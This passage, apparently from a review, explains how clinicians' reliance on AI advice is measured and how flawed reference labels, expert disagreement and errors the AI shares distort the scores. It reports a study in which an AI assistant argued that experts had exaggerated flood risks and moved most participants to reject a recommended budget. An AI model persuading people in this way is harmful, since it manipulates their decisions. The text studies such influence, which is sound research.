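| AI right in disagreements (q) | 1% of records wrong | 5% of records wrong | 10% of records wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

As the AI improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but the record wrongly marks its correct advice as mistaken just as often, so these cases become a larger share of the recorded mistakes. A hospital could upgrade to a better AI and see RSR fall even if its clinicians still chose correctly every time. If the hospital responded by training clinicians to resist the AI more, they would start rejecting good advice.

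If the hospital knows the error rate, it can correct the distortion. In the example, the AI is recorded as right in 82% of disagreements. With 10% of records wrong, the true figure is (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 90%. This implies that half of the 180 cases in the middle column are recording errors, and the hospital can use this to calculate the clinician's true scores. The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to what the AI advised and what the clinician chose, and it can be very imprecise when the AI makes few real mistakes.

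### When experts disagree about the answer

Many diagnoses have no answer that all experts accept, so researchers often treat the majority vote of a panel as correct. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) model another expert as a biased coin that matches the majority as often as the panel members did. If three out of five radiologists saw a disease on a scan, a sixth should match the majority about 60% of the time. That rate is only slightly better than guessing between two answers, and it is a poor measure of the sixth radiologist's skill.

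The test used chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, with three other radiologists for comparison. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time where the five almost completely agreed, but only 63% of the time where the vote was close. The model also reproduces the arithmetic of the clinician's RSR. If 10% of patients have a disease and an expert matches the majority on 90% of cases, only half of the expert's positive diagnoses will match the majority.

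Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. A hospital measuring reliance could calculate RAIR and RSR only on cases where the experts agree. The scores would be more trustworthy but would leave out the difficult cases, where clinicians may most want a second opinion.

### Errors that the AI shares

Recording errors are especially misleading when the AI makes the same ones, as it may if it learned from similar records. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 disagreements, and the record wrongly supports it in 50 of the other 100 but has no other errors. A clinician who always decides correctly gets credit for only 950 decisions, because the record is wrong in 50. A clinician who always follows the AI has the same measured accuracy, with credit for the 900 decisions where the AI is right and the 50 where the record contains the same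 mistake.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference answers can matter. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI's help and once without, 28 days apart. The X-rays, their official answers and the labels used to train the AI all came from the same public collection. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and judged 23 of the 50 too doubtful to call either way.

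| Correct answers taken from | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel, leaving out doubtful images | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The AI clearly helped when the researchers used the collection's labels as the correct answers, but the benefit was smaller and could be due to chance when they used the panel's. Most of the apparent gain had come from the doubtful images. How the researchers treated those images also affected whether the students seemed to over-rely more on the AI's positive or negative answers.

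The AI may still have helped. A real benefit is harder to detect with only 27 images, and the estimated effect shrank less than one might infer from the p-values, from an odds ratio of 1.23 to 1.16. Calling all 27 images positive would have scored 78%, which also left little room to see skill. The panel may be no closer to the truth than the collection's readers. Its members agreed only modestly before they met to settle their differences, and they may simply have graded more severely than those readers. The participants were students, and clinicians might use the advice differently.

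### What the switch fraction can show without a correct answer

The switch fraction avoids these problems because it needs only the initial decision, the advice and the final decision. *Personalized to Persuade* uses it for a question designed to have no correct answer. 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city that was planning flood barriers, and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the project's risks. After talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated those risks, they decided again.

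The assistant never told anyone to reject the budget, but the researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 166 changed to rejection, a switch fraction of 57.0%. Of the 116 who first rejected it, 11 (9.5%) changed to approval. Support for the experts' budget fell from 71% to 33%.

The difference between the two directions is good evidence that the assistant influenced people. If they were only having second thoughts, we would expect more movement towards approval. But the 9.5% is an imperfect comparison, because people who approved at first may have held their view less firmly. The experiment also had no group that decided twice without the assistant, so we don't know how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

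Evaluators can also use the switch fraction to compare forms of advice. The researchers randomly assigned people to an assistant that had a warm or neutral tone and either did or didn't tailor its explanations to their job and hobbies. The switch fraction ranged from 54% to 60% across the four versions, with no significant difference. A hospital could use the same method to test whether a new interface makes doctors follow an AI more often, without waiting for final diagnoses.

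The switch fraction could not show whether the change was good for patients. It depends on q as well as on RAIR and RSR, so very different behaviour can produce the same value. In the table, three groups of doctors choose between two diagnoses, and each group switches in 57% of disagreements.

| Doctors' behaviour | q | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy with initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt all the right advice and none of the wrong | 57% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
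| Switch at random | 50% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 50% |
| Adopt all the wrong advice and none of the right | 43% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

This range has no meaning in the flood-barrier experiment, because neither approving nor rejecting the budget was the correct answer. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, but without a correct answer we can't tell whether they were better at recognising a good argument or easier to mislead.

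Campagner and colleagues propose another measure that needs no correct answer. Their influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI between the initial and final decisions, adjusted for chance agreement. In the spinal X-ray experiment, the index was 0.46 for the less confident doctors and 0.16 for the more confident ones. The researchers had a reference diagnosis for each image, so they could also check which changes were improvements. Slightly more than half of the less confident doctors' changes were for the worse, while about three-quarters of the more confident doctors' changes were for the better. In this experiment, the group that moved further towards the AI gained less from it, though the figures come from only seven doctors and about 20 changed answers.
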